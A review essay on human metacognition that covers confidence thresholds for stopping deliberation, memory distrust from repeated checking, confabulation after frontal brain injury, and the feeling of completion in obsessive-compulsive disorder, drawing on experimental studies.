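People usually report less confidence in their slow answers than in their fast ones. If they stopped thinking at a fixed level of confidence, they would be about equally sure of both. In *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving*, Ackerman (2013) proposed that the confidence people require before they stop falls as they think, an idea known as the diminishing criterion model.

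Ackerman gave 44 students puzzles in which they had to find one word that combines with three others, such as "apple" for "pine", "crab" and "sauce". The students rated their confidence in their current idea three seconds after seeing each puzzle, every 15 seconds after that, and when they answered. Their confidence rose while they worked, but was lowest for the answers that took longest. When Ackerman sorted one group's puzzles into four sets by solving time, the students kept working on the second-fastest set after initial ratings that averaged 33%, but submitted answers in the slowest set with final ratings that averaged the same.

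Half the students had a "don't know" button, but they still submitted slow answers with low confidence. They pressed the button after 57 seconds on average, longer than they took to give answers. In a second experiment, with 40 students and 12 misleading problems, confidence again fell the longer students took. Only six of the 20 students who could answer "don't know" ever did.

The older explanation for this pattern is that people take a long response time as a sign that their answer is probably wrong. Ackerman replies that if they relied on that clue alone, time and confidence would be very closely related, but the correlations are usually moderate. The two figures of 33% don't settle the question either, because a student who is 33% sure after three seconds has good reason to expect progress, while one who is 33% sure after a minute does not. Someone who weighed the likely benefit of continuing,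 as Zhou and colleagues recommend for language models, would also continue in the first case and stop in the second.

Either way, this behaviour may be sensible, since a falling threshold was also the best policy in Malhotra and colleagues' calculations. The students also didn't overclaim in these late answers, because they reported how unsure they were.

In *It's Time to Opt Out*, Ackerman added a rule for giving up to the model: people decline to answer when their confidence falls below a lower threshold, however long they have been thinking. In the first experiment, 42 undergraduates worked on verbal analogies, gaining two points for a right answer, losing two for a wrong one, and scoring nothing for "I don't know". They declined 13% of the items. Their confidence averaged 30% on these and 73% on the answers they submitted. Confidence in submitted answers fell with thinking time (average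 correlation −0.37), but confidence in declined answers did not change reliably.

Two groups of 50 people, who were recruited online and could earn small bonuses, behaved similarly whether the button read "I don't know" or invited them to skip the item. People seem to keep the same lower threshold throughout, unlike the program in *Conformal Thinking*, which gives up more readily as a trace gets longer.

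In this task, confidence and the decision to submit were closely linked, with a rank correlation of 0.90 or higher in all three groups. However, people rated their confidence immediately before they decided, which may have made the link stronger than usual.

The evidence is less clear on how far people adjust the lower threshold to the stakes. In an experiment by Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), recounted by Ackerman, people gained one point for a right answer and lost either one point or ten for a wrong one. By the exam formula given earlier, they should answer when more than 50% sure under the small penalty and more than 91% sure under the large one. They declined 39% of questions under the small penalty and 45% under the large one, and the highest confidence at which they declined also rose. Across Ackerman's three experiments, with 596 people in all, incentives also changed how often people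 declined. But their average confidence when declining stayed about the same, although it would be expected to change if the threshold moved.

### Changing confidence while accuracy stays the same

People are usually both more confident and more accurate on easy questions, so it is hard to tell which of the two makes them stop. *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making* (Desender, Boldt and Yeung, 2018) separated them by having people judge the average colour of a group of shapes. This task gets harder when the average is closer to the boundary between two colours, or when the shapes' colours vary more. The study balanced these two kinds of difficulty so that people were right equally often, but people were still less confident when the colours varied more.

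In a further experiment, 20 people could seek more information before deciding. They sought it more often in the condition where they were less confident, although they were equally accurate in both conditions. A preregistered replication with 50 new people gave the same result.

This is close to the test for a common cause proposed in the previous section, because when people's felt confidence changed, so did the point at which they stopped gathering information. The effect works in both directions. With uniform shapes, people were surer and settled for less information, though they were no more accurate. These are small shifts in ordinary behaviour, and neither condition produced anything as extreme as a confabulated memory or an hour of checking. But they are consistent with a single signal that can push a person towards either failure.

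The main objection is that Desender, Boldt and Yeung changed the shapes rather than confidence itself, and a messy display might make people want a second look for reasons unrelated to confidence. Brain recordings help a little. In *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, Desender, Murphy and colleagues (2019) identified a neural signal of confidence, arising after a decision, that predicted whether people would seek more information. Prediction does not establish cause, though. Repeating the test with other ways of shifting confidence would be more convincing. Rahnev, in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, reviews a growing number of manipulations that raise confidence without raising accuracy. If several unrelated ones all changed information seeking, a special effect of messy displays would be an unlikely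 explanation.

Baptista, Maheu and colleagues (2021) studied checking more directly in *Joint contributions of metacognition and self-beliefs to uncertainty-guided checking behavior*. They asked 28 healthy people to judge whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right, and let them replay the display as often as they liked before answering. People checked more when the motion was harder to see. This effect was stronger in people whose confidence ratings better separated their right answers from their wrong ones, and weaker in people whose questionnaire answers showed a general distrust of their own minds.

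At the same level of difficulty, people were less accurate when they checked by replaying the display than when they answered immediately. Baptista and colleagues suggest that the replays may have confused people because the dots appeared in new positions each time, or that repeated checking may interfere with perception. A simpler possibility is that people, who chose when to check, did so when their attention had lapsed and would have done badly on those trials anyway.

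Baptista and colleagues also measured confidence without asking for a number. People judged two displays and then picked the judgement they thought more likely to be right. Their accuracy in this choice barely correlated with the quality of their confidence ratings (0.04) and did not predict how they checked. With only 28 people, the study could easily have missed a modest correlation. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every measure of confidence reflects the same signal.

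### When checking lowers confidence

The experiments so far showed confidence affecting checking, but checking also affects confidence. In *Repeated checking causes memory distrust*, van den Hout and Kindt (2003) had healthy people use a mouse to operate a gas stove on a computer screen. On each trial, participants turned on three of six gas rings, turned them off again and checked that they were off. After the first trial, they reported which rings they had checked and rated how confident they were in that memory and how vivid and detailed it was.

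One group then repeated the task with the stove, while a control group did the same with virtual light bulbs. After about twenty trials, everyone used the stove again and answered the same questions. In two experiments, with 39 and 40 people, those who had kept checking the stove were much less confident in their memory of the last check, and remembered it less vividly and in less detail. They were still as good at identifying the rings. The control group showed no such decline.

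The control group may have stayed confident because taking the first test prompted them to pay attention to the last one. Van den Hout and Kindt left out the first test in a third experiment, with two groups of 20, and found the same difference between the groups.

They propose that repetition makes the task familiar, and people stop noticing what familiar things look like. They then remember few sensory details and take that as a sign that they can't trust the memory. This resembles Koriat's theory, in which people judge their memory by how much comes to mind. Recalling extra wrong letters made people too sure in Koriat's experiment, while missing detail makes people who repeatedly check a stove less sure of a memory that is mostly right.

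Radomsky, Gilchrist and Dussault (2006) found the same effect with a real stove, which half of their 50 students checked repeatedly. Van den Hout, van Dis and colleagues (2017) combine that experiment with others in a meta-analysis, *OCD-like checking in the lab*. They measure effects as Hedges's *g*, the difference between the groups in standard deviations, where 0.8 usually counts as large. Repeatedly checking the real stove reduced vividness by 0.65 and detail by 0.69, while the first two virtual experiments had reduced vividness by 1.42 and 1.56.

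| Effect of repeated checking | Studies | Average reduction (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in memory | 28 | 0.89 | 0.72 to 1.05 |
| Vividness | 27 | 0.90 | 0.73 to 1.07 |
| Detail | 27 | 0.87 | 0.71 to 1.03 |
| Accuracy | 17 | 0.34 | 0.21 to 0.47 |

The last row shows a small loss of accuracy from checking when the 17 studies are combined, although only three found a significant loss on their own. This qualifies the original claim that checking leaves accuracy intact. Some of the lost confidence may therefore be justified, but Van den Hout and colleagues think most of it can't be, because only a minority of people made errors. They also estimate that the effect on confidence, which varies a good deal between studies, could be anywhere from 0.17 to 1.60 in a new population.

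They also ran a new experiment with 88 students, using a program that recorded every click. Confidence again fell only in the students who had kept checking the same kind of object. Trials got faster with practice, especially over the first ten, which is consistent with checking becoming automatic. Unexpectedly, about 85% of the students could say which items they had been told to check, but the recordings showed that fewer than half had checked exactly those items. Someone who makes this kind of mistake has some reason to doubt the check, even if they remember the instructions perfectly.

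In all these experiments, the researchers decided how often people checked, so the checking must have caused the loss of confidence. For the same reason, the experiments do not show that lower confidence would have made anyone check again. Desender, Boldt and Yeung's results suggest that it might, but in their task a further look provided useful information. If checking lowers a person's confidence and lower confidence makes that person check again, checking could sustain itself.

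The worked example from the previous section shows why this makes the original fault hard to find. Suppose someone with an accurate signal is 92% sure that the stove is off, a log-odds of 2.5, but will not leave until they are 99% sure. Their only fault is that their threshold is too high. If each check lowers their felt confidence by 0.2 in log-odds, they will feel only 62% sure after ten checks, and someone who met them then would conclude that their signal was too low. A threshold of 90% would have let them leave before the first check, but not after the tenth.

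A correlation between low confidence and frequent checking therefore cannot show whether doubt started the checking. A high threshold may have started it instead, and the checking may then have produced the doubt. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to measure confidence before the checking begins, or experimentally control either the checking or the confidence. This is especially difficult with patients who have obsessive-compulsive disorder, because they may have been checking for years before anyone tests their confidence.

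## False certainty after brain injury

Confabulation often has a clearer starting point than compulsive checking. For example, after a blood vessel in the brain bursts, someone whose memory was reliable can begin describing events that never happened, without any sign of doubt. Researchers can compare these patients with people who have similar injuries but do not confabulate, and look for what only the confabulators have lost.

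The vessel is often the anterior communicating artery, which joins the left and right arteries supplying the front of the brain. Its wall can swell into a pouch, called an aneurysm, and if the aneurysm bursts, it can damage the underside of the frontal lobes. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist hospitalized after such a rupture. She believed she worked at the hospital and repeatedly walked out of therapy sessions because she thought she had patients to see.

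Korsakoff's syndrome is a severe amnesia caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), most often in people who have drunk heavily for years. Patients typically remember nothing of the previous day, but when someone asks what they did, they often give a detailed account. According to Hirstein's *Self-Deception and Confabulation* (2000), they either make it up on the spot or take it from a much older memory.

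Memory loss alone does not have this effect. In his later *Introduction* (2009) to a collection on confabulation, Hirstein notes that many patients with damage only to the hippocampus or other parts of the temporal lobes freely admit that they can't remember. He therefore thinks confabulation requires damage both to a source of knowledge, such as memory, and to the processes that should reject a bad answer.

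### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

Provoked confabulations are false answers that people give when questioned or tested on their memory. Healthy people produce them too, for example when someone pushes them for details of a half-forgotten holiday. Spontaneous confabulations occur without prompting, and patients sometimes act on them, as the psychiatrist did.

Patients can have spontaneous confabulation without the provoked kind, or the reverse, so the spontaneous kind is not just a more severe version of the other. In one group of patients with similarly poor memories, those who added more wrong words when recalling a list tended to recall more of the right ones. A low threshold for reporting memories would have this effect, since someone who reports whatever comes to mind will get more words right and more wrong. Spontaneous confabulation did not follow this pattern, so it needs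 another explanation.

Spontaneous confabulators also resist correction. One patient in Berne was sure he was in Bordeaux. He agreed that the view from the window did not look like Bordeaux, but still insisted he was there.

### Equal confidence in true and false memories

Gilboa, Alain and colleagues (2006), in *Mechanisms of Spontaneous Confabulations*, tested four patients who confabulated, eight patients with similar injuries who did not, and 16 healthy people. Only the confabulating patients accepted highly implausible false details. Their confidence was also nearly the same whether they were right or wrong.

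The implausible details are informative because people need little memory to reject them. Someone who has forgotten a wedding might accept that it rained, but should reject the claim that it took place underwater. Accepting such a claim suggests a failure of checking, on top of any failure of memory.

Equal confidence in right and wrong answers means that discrimination is close to chance. In the equation from the worked example, this is a gain near zero, and the patients' certainty suggests a large positive bias. With a gain of 0.1 and a bias of +2.5, an answer with a 27% chance of being right feels 92% certain, and one with a 95% chance feels 94% certain. Without the bias, the same answers would feel 48% and 57% certain, and neither would reach a threshold of 90%. A gain near zero could therefore produce either overconfidence or endless deliberation, depending on the bias.

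Gilboa and colleagues propose that people normally check their memories in two ways. A fast, unconscious check produces an immediate feeling of rightness, like the one Thompson studies in reasoning. In a slower, deliberate check, people look for contradictions and ask whether the memory makes sense. If almost every memory passes the fast check, the person has little reason to start the slow one. This could explain why confabulators tend to err towards certainty, since they accept a memory unless something makes them doubt it.

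The comparison with eight similar patients makes it less likely that brain injury in general explains the results. But there were only four confabulators, so one unusual patient could change the average considerably.

### Memories that do not belong to the present

Schnider has a different explanation for spontaneous confabulation. He notes that patients' false ideas mostly come from real experiences, often old habits. The psychiatrist, for instance, really had treated patients. Schnider's account is that confabulating patients have lost the ability to sense that a memory has nothing to do with the present.

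To test this ability, Schnider shows people a long series of pictures and asks them to point out any that repeat. In the first run, any picture that looks familiar must be a repeat. The second run uses the same pictures in a different order, and people must report only repeats within that run. Every picture now looks familiar, so people can no longer identify repeats by familiarity.

Healthy people find the second run easy, and amnesic patients who do not confabulate do about as well on it as on the first. Confabulating patients falsely claim much more often that they have already seen a picture during the current run. In a version with four runs, they detected about as many of the real repeats as the other amnesic patients did, but their false claims increased from run to run. They had learned about as much as the others but failed to set aside what they learned in earlier runs.

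Recordings of brain activity in healthy people suggest that this sorting happens early. Pictures familiar only from the first run produced a distinctive response after 200 to 300 milliseconds, whereas activity related to recognition appeared after 400 to 600. Schnider concludes that the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eyes, flags an irrelevant memory before the person recognises what it is. Without that flag, patients would not feel the doubt that prompts people to check a memory.

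He suggests that the flag comes from extinction, the ability to learn that something no longer predicts what it used to. In one experiment, amnesic patients had to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Those who confused past and present learned the rule as well as the others, but had more trouble switching to the other face when the target failed to appear. Dopamine, a chemical messenger important in learning from rewards, also affects the picture task. On a very difficult version, healthy people made more false claims after taking L-DOPA, which the brain converts to dopamine, than after taking risperidone, which blocks it.

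Patients' recovery supports the account too. Researchers followed eight spontaneous confabulators for up to five years or more. Seven stopped confabulating, and as they did, their performance on the picture task returned to normal. The eighth, who had very extensive orbitofrontal damage, continued to confabulate and fail the task.

However, the task may predict confabulation poorly when researchers select patients with a single cause of injury, as Gilboa and colleagues did, rather than matching them by severity of amnesia. Schnider accepts this limitation and says his account applies to only a small proportion of the patients who confabulate in conversation. He adds that most people with a typical orbitofrontal injury never develop lasting confusion about the present.

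*A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* sets out a more basic objection from the neuropsychologist Gianfranco Dalla Barba. If the frontal cortex selects true memories and rejects false ones, it needs some way to tell which are true, as if a little person inside the brain were choosing. The paper proposes instead that a damaged orbitofrontal cortex sends distorted information to the hippocampus, and the patient then experiences that information as a true memory. The objection has more force against a general detector of truth than against Schnider's filter, which needs only a signal that an expected event did not happen. Some nerve cells in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys fire when an expected event does not happen.

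In both Schnider's account and this alternative, the original fault occurs before the patient judges how confident to be. If an old memory feels exactly like a current one, the patient's certainty may be a reasonable response to misleading evidence. That would favour the separate-causes account, because a fault in sorting old memories from current ones would not obviously affect when someone stops checking a sum.

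One of Schnider's patients shows how a change of threshold can hide a faulty signal. He was so suspicious of the second run that he said "no" to every picture, and so made no false claims. When the researchers repeated the test and told him that correct recognitions would also count, he made the usual errors. He had become more willing to say "yes", though his ability to tell old from current had presumably not changed. The same faulty signal seems to have led first to excessive caution and then to overclaiming. Still, rejecting every picture is not endless deliberation, since a person can do it without thinking for long.

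### A confidence signal without its content

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the large bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Afterwards the left hemisphere, which controls speech, cannot name an object that only the right hemisphere has seen. Patients often answer questions about it anyway. In one test, a patient's right hemisphere saw a snow scene while his left hemisphere saw a chicken claw. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, pointed to a picture of a shovel. When the experimenter asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

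Hirstein describes an experiment on two such patients, AA and LB, meant to find the source of their confidence. Each patient kept his eyes on the nose of an assistant sitting opposite while an experimenter held up one of about ten objects. The object was either to the patient's left, where only his right hemisphere could see it, or behind his head, where neither could. The patient tried to name the object and rated his confidence from one to five.

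The measure of confabulation left out correct answers:

confabulation index = wrong / (wrong + don't know)

A patient who gave six wrong answers and said "I don't know" four times would score 0.6. Both patients were about twice as likely to confabulate when the right hemisphere had seen the object. They were also more confident on those trials, which Hirstein takes as evidence that they were not just guessing to satisfy the experimenter.

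Hirstein suggests that the right hemisphere signals to the left that it has the answer. Connections deeper in the brain, which the surgery leaves intact, might carry this signal even though they cannot carry the answer. He also considers the reverse, that the right hemisphere normally sends an alarm when it lacks the answer and people confabulate when the alarm fails to arrive. As indirect support, he notes that right-hemisphere damage can weaken or abolish the skin's electrical response to arousal, which he thinks may accompany such an alarm.

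A signal that an answer is available closely resembles a false feeling of knowing when the answer doesn't come with it. A strong feeling of knowing usually makes healthy people search longer, but AA and LB answered instead. If Hirstein is right, the experiment is a good example of the bias account, because the signal grew stronger without any useful evidence and the patients became more confident and more willing to answer.

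A related case suggests another explanation. When researchers showed a picture of Hitler to a patient's right hemisphere, the patient could not name him but said that the person had done something negative. If such vague information can cross between the hemispheres, AA and LB may have received a few real clues about the objects and so had more reason to guess. The index cannot rule this out because it counts near misses and wild guesses equally. Hirstein reports neither the number of trials nor the scores, and a result from two patients needs replication.

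Hirstein attributes confabulation to "epistemic overconfidence" and calls its opposite "epistemic overprudence", in which a person refuses to commit to anything that leaves room for doubt. This contrast is the closest early statement of the idea that the two lie on a single scale. His examples of overprudence are a weather forecaster who always says "Can't be sure" and a general who never gives an order because he never knows the right strategy. He considers both extremes harmful, since an answer that might be wrong is sometimes better than none.

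However, overprudence differs from endless deliberation, since the forecaster can immediately decline to answer and think no further about it. The general is closer to endless deliberation, and compulsive checking may be closer still. Hirstein treats overprudence as a bad strategy rather than the result of a confidence signal that is too low, and nobody in the experiment showed it.

### One check or several?

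A single scale of confidence would be easier to defend if all confabulation came from the same fault, but Gilboa and colleagues doubt that one mechanism explains it all. In *Brain Fiction*, Hirstein extends the idea of confabulation from amnesia to delusions and even to the excuses that healthy people invent, and argues that they all involve a failure of checking. Langdon (2009), reviewing the book in *Confabulation and delusion*, doubts that any single checking mechanism could account for such different cases.

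Hirstein later suggested that people may have a set of monitors, each responsible for certain kinds of information, rather than a single one. This would help to explain why patients can deny that an arm is paralysed yet have no obvious memory problem. He still looks for a common element, and points to the unusually weak bodily arousal found in many kinds of confabulator. He suggests that people may need to feel uncertainty physically before they take their doubts seriously.

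Even judgements about memory do not all seem to depend on one signal. One such judgement is the feeling of knowing, which guides the search for an answer. *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* describes a study in which this feeling was less accurate in people with Korsakoff's syndrome than in other amnesic patients, although both groups recognised answers equally well. It also reports that damage to the right ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower inner surface of the frontal lobe, made the feeling of knowing less accurate but left judgements of confidence in answers intact.

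Not all frontal damage causes overconfidence. In *Explicit and implicit monitoring in neurodegeneration and stroke*, people with Alzheimer's disease overestimated their performance, and this was related to shrinkage of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Patients with frontal strokes or frontotemporal dementia did not show the same problem when they rated their confidence.

### Which account the injuries favour

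*Memory, decision-making, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmpfc)* (Hebscher, Barkan-Abramski and colleagues, 2016) tested monitoring and control separately. Patients with frontal damage answered every question in a general knowledge quiz and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They then chose which answers to submit, aiming to do as well as possible. Damage to the part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex below the corpus callosum was associated with poor estimates. Patients whose damage also included the posterior orbitofrontal cortex had trouble deciding what to submit.

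Patients who were still confabulating did worse at both tasks than patients who had never confabulated. Those who had stopped confabulating still made poor estimates, but their decisions about what to submit were normal. This suggests that poor monitoring is not enough to keep someone confabulating if control is intact.

It is unclear how the former confabulators managed this. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* raises the possibility that recovering patients still have false memories but have learned to mistrust them. If so, they may have raised their threshold, as Schnider's suspicious patient did. But Hebscher and colleagues compared different people, so the former confabulators might have had less extensive injuries. The result also differs from what Schnider's work would suggest, because his patients regained the ability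 to sort memories when they stopped confabulating. The two findings are easier to reconcile if confidence in general knowledge and the sense of what is current depend on different checks.

The weak-signal account fits spontaneous confabulation best, though it also needs a positive bias to explain why patients are so sure. Gilboa and colleagues' patients could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, which counts against the threshold and decoupling accounts, since both assume a sound signal. A bias alone would not explain this result either, because it would raise confidence in right and wrong answers alike and leave the difference between them intact.

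False certainty often governs behaviour, which is a further problem for the decoupling account. Hirstein describes an experiment with patients who denied that their left side was paralysed. They could earn $5 for screwing in a light bulb, which takes one hand, or $10 for tying a shoe, which takes two. They consistently chose the shoe and failed, while patients who knew they were paralysed chose the bulb. The faulty control that Hebscher and colleagues found in current confabulators may therefore add to a faulty signal, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

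The evidence that the same signal could also cause endless deliberation is much weaker. Damage to a different region, the parietal lobe towards the back of the brain, can lower confidence without reducing accuracy. *Continuous Theta Burst Stimulation of Angular Gyrus Reduces Subjective Recollection* found a similar effect in healthy people after using magnetic stimulation to disrupt part of the left parietal lobe. They became less confident in their correct memories of where information had come from, but their memory was as accurate as before.

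Two regions could still contribute to one signal, even if damage to one raises it and damage to the other lowers it. If that signal also controls stopping, patients with parietal damage should keep checking longer than other people when they are free to decide when to stop, and patients with ventromedial damage should stop sooner. If the causes are separate, patients with parietal damage could doubt their memories and still stop checking at the usual time.

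## Failure to stop in obsessive-compulsive disorder

Unlike confabulating patients, who act on beliefs they ought to doubt, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) often know that a door is locked but go back to check it anyway. Between 1% and 2% of people have the disorder at some time in their lives. Its symptoms are obsessions (unwanted thoughts that keep returning) and compulsions (acts, such as checking or washing, that a person feels driven to repeat). Most patients recognise that their compulsions are excessive.

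A patient who agrees that the door is locked may still not feel sure of it. If feeling sure is what ends the checking, the fault could lie in the confidence signal, even though the behavior looks like decoupling, in which the patient has the right belief but it doesn't control what they do.

### The feeling that a task is finished

Szechtman and Woody (2004), in *Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder as a Disturbance of Security Motivation*, propose that patients lack the normal feeling of having done enough. They compare it to the feeling that ends thirst. A dehydrated person stops drinking within minutes, long before the body has absorbed the water, because drinking itself produces a sense of having had enough.

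They argue that protection from danger needs a similar feeling because nothing in the outside world shows that danger has gone. A predator that an animal can no longer see may still be close by. Checking could therefore go on forever unless something internal ended it.

In their theory, a sign of possible danger first activates a motive to seek safety, which fades only slowly on its own. The motive triggers a protective act, such as washing or checking. The act produces a feeling of knowing that the task is complete, which shuts down the motive and the sense of danger. Szechtman and Woody call this feeling "yedasentience", from the Hebrew for knowing and the Latin for feeling. It differs from the feeling of knowing in memory research, which keeps people searching for a name they can't recall. Just as feeling full is more than not being hungry, yedasentience is more than an absence of anxiety.

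There are good reasons for such a system to be cautious. Woody and Szechtman (2011), in *Adaptation to potential threat*, point out that many false alarms can harm an animal less than one missed predator, although watching for danger leaves less time for eating. Under the exam formula, a 99-point penalty for a mistake calls for 99% certainty. Long checking can therefore make sense when the stakes are high, but the theory has to explain why patients continue even when they think they have done enough.

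The psychologist G. F. Reed interviewed more than 60 patients about what a compulsion feels like. About 70% described a lack of willpower, and only 4% stressed the force of the compulsion. Another 16% described being stuck, like the patient who said, "I can't convince myself that I've finished what I'm doing." Reed concluded that patients lack something that would make them stop. The answers support that conclusion, but only the 16% who felt stuck clearly described a missing sense of completion. A person who blames weak willpower may well feel that the task is finished but be unable to stop.

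Szechtman and Woody write that patients either cannot generate the feeling or generate one too weak to switch off the motive. If the feeling is a confidence signal, the first fault resembles the low gain in the worked example, where evidence accumulates but felt confidence hardly rises. The second is closer to decoupling.

### Is the problem starting or stopping?

In *Is Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder a Disturbance of Security Motivation?*, Taylor, McKay and Abramowitz (2005) reply that compulsions may start too easily rather than end too late. For example, seeing a kitchen knife can make a patient picture stabbing their child, which then makes them check that the child is safe. On this view, the obsession is the more basic problem and the compulsion is a response to it. They also dispute the claim that compulsions typically come in a few long bouts, because length and frequency vary widely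 between patients and within the same patient.

They also found a mistake in the original article, which claimed that 51% of patients have compulsions without obsessions. The studies it cited gave no such figure, and one of them put it at 6%. In their reply, *Motivation, Time Course, and Heterogeneity in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, Woody and Szechtman accept the correction and give a figure of 5% or less, but deny that the theory depends on it. They argue that a single motive could produce both the obsessive thoughts and the compulsive act. A thirsty person thinks constantly about water before drinking, but it would be odd to say that people drink to get rid of those thoughts.

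It is also hard to tell from behaviour alone whether someone has failed to stop or has started again. Woody and Szechtman describe someone who checked some equipment carefully and then went back three times in one evening, first on foot, then by bus and finally by taxi. The return trips could be three new bouts or part of a single bout that never properly ended. Woody and Szechtman suggest that if the person stays uneasy between trips, the first bout probably hasn't ended, but if the worry disappears for long periods, something is probably restarting it.

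Taylor and colleagues raise two objections that matter more to the question of a common cause. First, OCD takes very different forms. Some patients collect old milk cartons, and one had the theme song of *The Flintstones* running through her head. Neither symptom has an obvious connection to a sense of safety. Second, patients also differ from healthy people on tasks that involve no danger, including tests of reasoning and of confidence in memory. A fault confined to self-protection should not have such wide effects.

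An experiment that Szechtman and Woody themselves cite raises the same problem. In 1971, Milner, Beech and Walker asked people to judge whether a tone had been played. People with obsessional symptoms detected the tone as well as others did and were no more inclined to say yes or no, but they asked more often to hear the trial again. The tone posed no danger, so the result fits a general demand for more evidence at least as well as a fault in a system for avoiding harm.

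Woody and Szechtman answer the objection about variety by pointing out that a broken arm and a broken leg cause different disabilities, although both are fractures. The brain has separate circuits for different protective acts, and the symptoms may depend on which circuit is faulty. They concede that the theory fits checking best, probably fits washing, fits hoarding less well and fits musical obsessions worst. Some of what doctors now call OCD may therefore be a different disorder. This defends the theory, but it means giving up the idea of a single stopping signal for everything a person does.

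Taylor and colleagues also note that cognitive therapy, in which patients examine their beliefs about their own thoughts, helps many people, although the original theory implied that more thinking could not fix the problem. Woody and Szechtman reply that a treatment can work without showing what caused the illness, since aspirin relieves a cold even though a lack of aspirin didn't cause it. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why therapy that works through thought should change a feeling that deliberate thought supposedly can't reach.

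### Blocking the feeling with hypnosis

If a missing feeling causes excessive washing, blocking that feeling in healthy people should make them wash for longer. Woody, Lewis and colleagues (2005) tested this with hypnosis in *Induction of compulsive-like washing by blocking the feeling of knowing*. They recruited 91 people who were easy to hypnotise and 58 who were not. Under hypnosis, some participants imagined touching something disgusting, such as vomit or dirty toilet water, while others imagined something relaxing. The experimenter then told half of each group that washing their hands would bring little or no satisfaction, and the rest that it would feel as satisfying as usual. Everyone then washed for as long as they liked.

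The suggestion lengthened washing by about 20 seconds in highly hypnotizable people who had imagined contamination. It made no real difference to those who had imagined relaxing, or to people who were hard to hypnotize. Participants who had imagined something relaxing washed for about 21 seconds on average.

The experiment changed how satisfied people felt while their hands were never dirty, so it is stronger evidence than a correlation. It shows that less satisfaction can lead to more washing. The highly hypnotizable participants may still have been doing what they thought the experimenter wanted. Woody and colleagues argue against this because a wish to please would also have affected the people who imagined relaxing. But someone whose hands feel filthy has reason to take a lack of satisfaction as a hint to keep washing, and someone who has just imagined relaxing with a book does not.

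Three other participants washed for about five minutes, and the experimenter had to stop two of them. Woody and colleagues excluded all three from the main analysis as outliers. All three had imagined contamination and heard the suggestion that washing would not satisfy them, which fits the theory. But one was hard to hypnotise, so the suggestion should not have affected that person.

The experiment is also only half of the test for a common cause, because nobody strengthened the feeling to see whether people would stop too soon and claim that dirty hands were clean. Nobody asked participants how likely their hands were to be clean either, so the suggestion may have changed how washing felt without changing confidence.

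### Washers and checkers

*When Too Much Is Not Enough* (Hinds, Woody and colleagues, 2012) compared starting and stopping directly in patients. The participants were 57 people with OCD whose main symptom was washing and 57 people without a disorder. Each participant moved a hand around for two minutes in a bin of clean foam beads, dry diapers or wet diapers. They then washed for up to 30 seconds, and later washed again for as long as they wanted.

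The researchers measured alertness to danger from people's heartbeats, so they did not have to rely on what people said. Heart rate normally rises and falls slightly with each breath, and this variation shrinks when a person becomes wary of a possible threat. The researchers recorded the variation before the task, after contact with the bin and after each wash.

After touching the diapers, patients and controls were about equally alert and felt about equally contaminated, which counts against the idea that patients simply react too strongly to begin with. The first wash calmed the controls more than the patients. The patients spent much longer on the second wash, and afterwards their heart readings no longer differed significantly from the controls', but they were still less satisfied.

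The patients did stop washing, but they felt less satisfied than the controls when they stopped. If everyone washed until satisfaction reached one fixed level, both groups should have finished equally satisfied. Patients may lower their threshold as they wash, as students seemed to do when they submitted late, doubtful answers to Ackerman's word puzzles. Or they may stop for another reason, such as tiredness or embarrassment. Hinds and colleagues suggest that the stop signal has an early part, reflected in heart activity, and a later part, reflected in satisfaction. Similarly, drinking water can fill the stomach and briefly suppress hunger without providing nourishment. The researchers predict that patients who lack the later signal will easily become alarmed again, but their experiment did not test this.

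A second experiment used the wet diapers with 13 patients whose main symptom was checking and 15 controls. Washing calmed both groups about equally, and they washed for about as long and were about as satisfied. The patients' trouble stopping apparently didn't extend to washing. If OCD damaged one general signal for stopping, washing should have calmed these patients poorly too.

With only 13 patients, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. A better test is to reverse the roles and see whether patients who wash can stop checking. *In the Wake of a Possible Mistake* (Hinds, Woody and colleagues, 2015) did this with eight patients who checked, seven who washed and eight controls. Participants sorted coloured pills into a weekly pillbox, supposedly to test a new system for reducing medication errors. The experimenter then told them that the system was intended for people with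 cancer, that earlier participants had often made dangerous mistakes without realising it, and that memory for such tasks can be wrong. Everyone had 90 seconds to compare their pillbox with a correct one.

| Group | After washing | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who mainly wash | Calmed less than controls | Calmed and became very confident |
| Patients who mainly check | Calmed like controls | Stayed alert and unsure |

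The patients who checked used more of the available time, averaging 80 seconds, compared with 60 for the controls and 66 for the patients who washed, but their heart readings had barely improved. They were about as calm as healthy people in an earlier experiment who had sat for 90 seconds without checking anything. When all three groups could check again for as long as they wanted, the patients who checked took 61 seconds, compared with 25 for the controls and 39 for the patients who washed.

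Participants rated their confidence before and after the first check. The groups differed mainly afterwards, when the check had made the other two groups extremely confident but left these patients unsure. A constant negative bias would have lowered the patients' confidence by a similar amount both times. The pattern looks more like a low gain, in which good evidence produces too little confidence.

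The samples were tiny, and the patients who checked had more severe OCD overall, which could explain why only they had trouble stopping. The researchers call the result a demonstration of a principle. Together with the larger washing experiment, though, it makes a single faulty general signal unlikely. A general confidence signal could still fit these results if the fault lay in its inputs, so that checking added too little to the signal in one patient and washing added too little in another.

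### Asking for more certainty

Another explanation is that patients need more proof before they stop, which Salkovskis and Wahl call "elevated evidence requirements". They interviewed 24 people with checking compulsions, 22 with anxiety and 26 with neither about recent times when they had felt a need to check and times when they had checked out of habit. The checkers rated both objective criteria for stopping and subjective ones, such as whether the act felt right, as more important than the other groups did.

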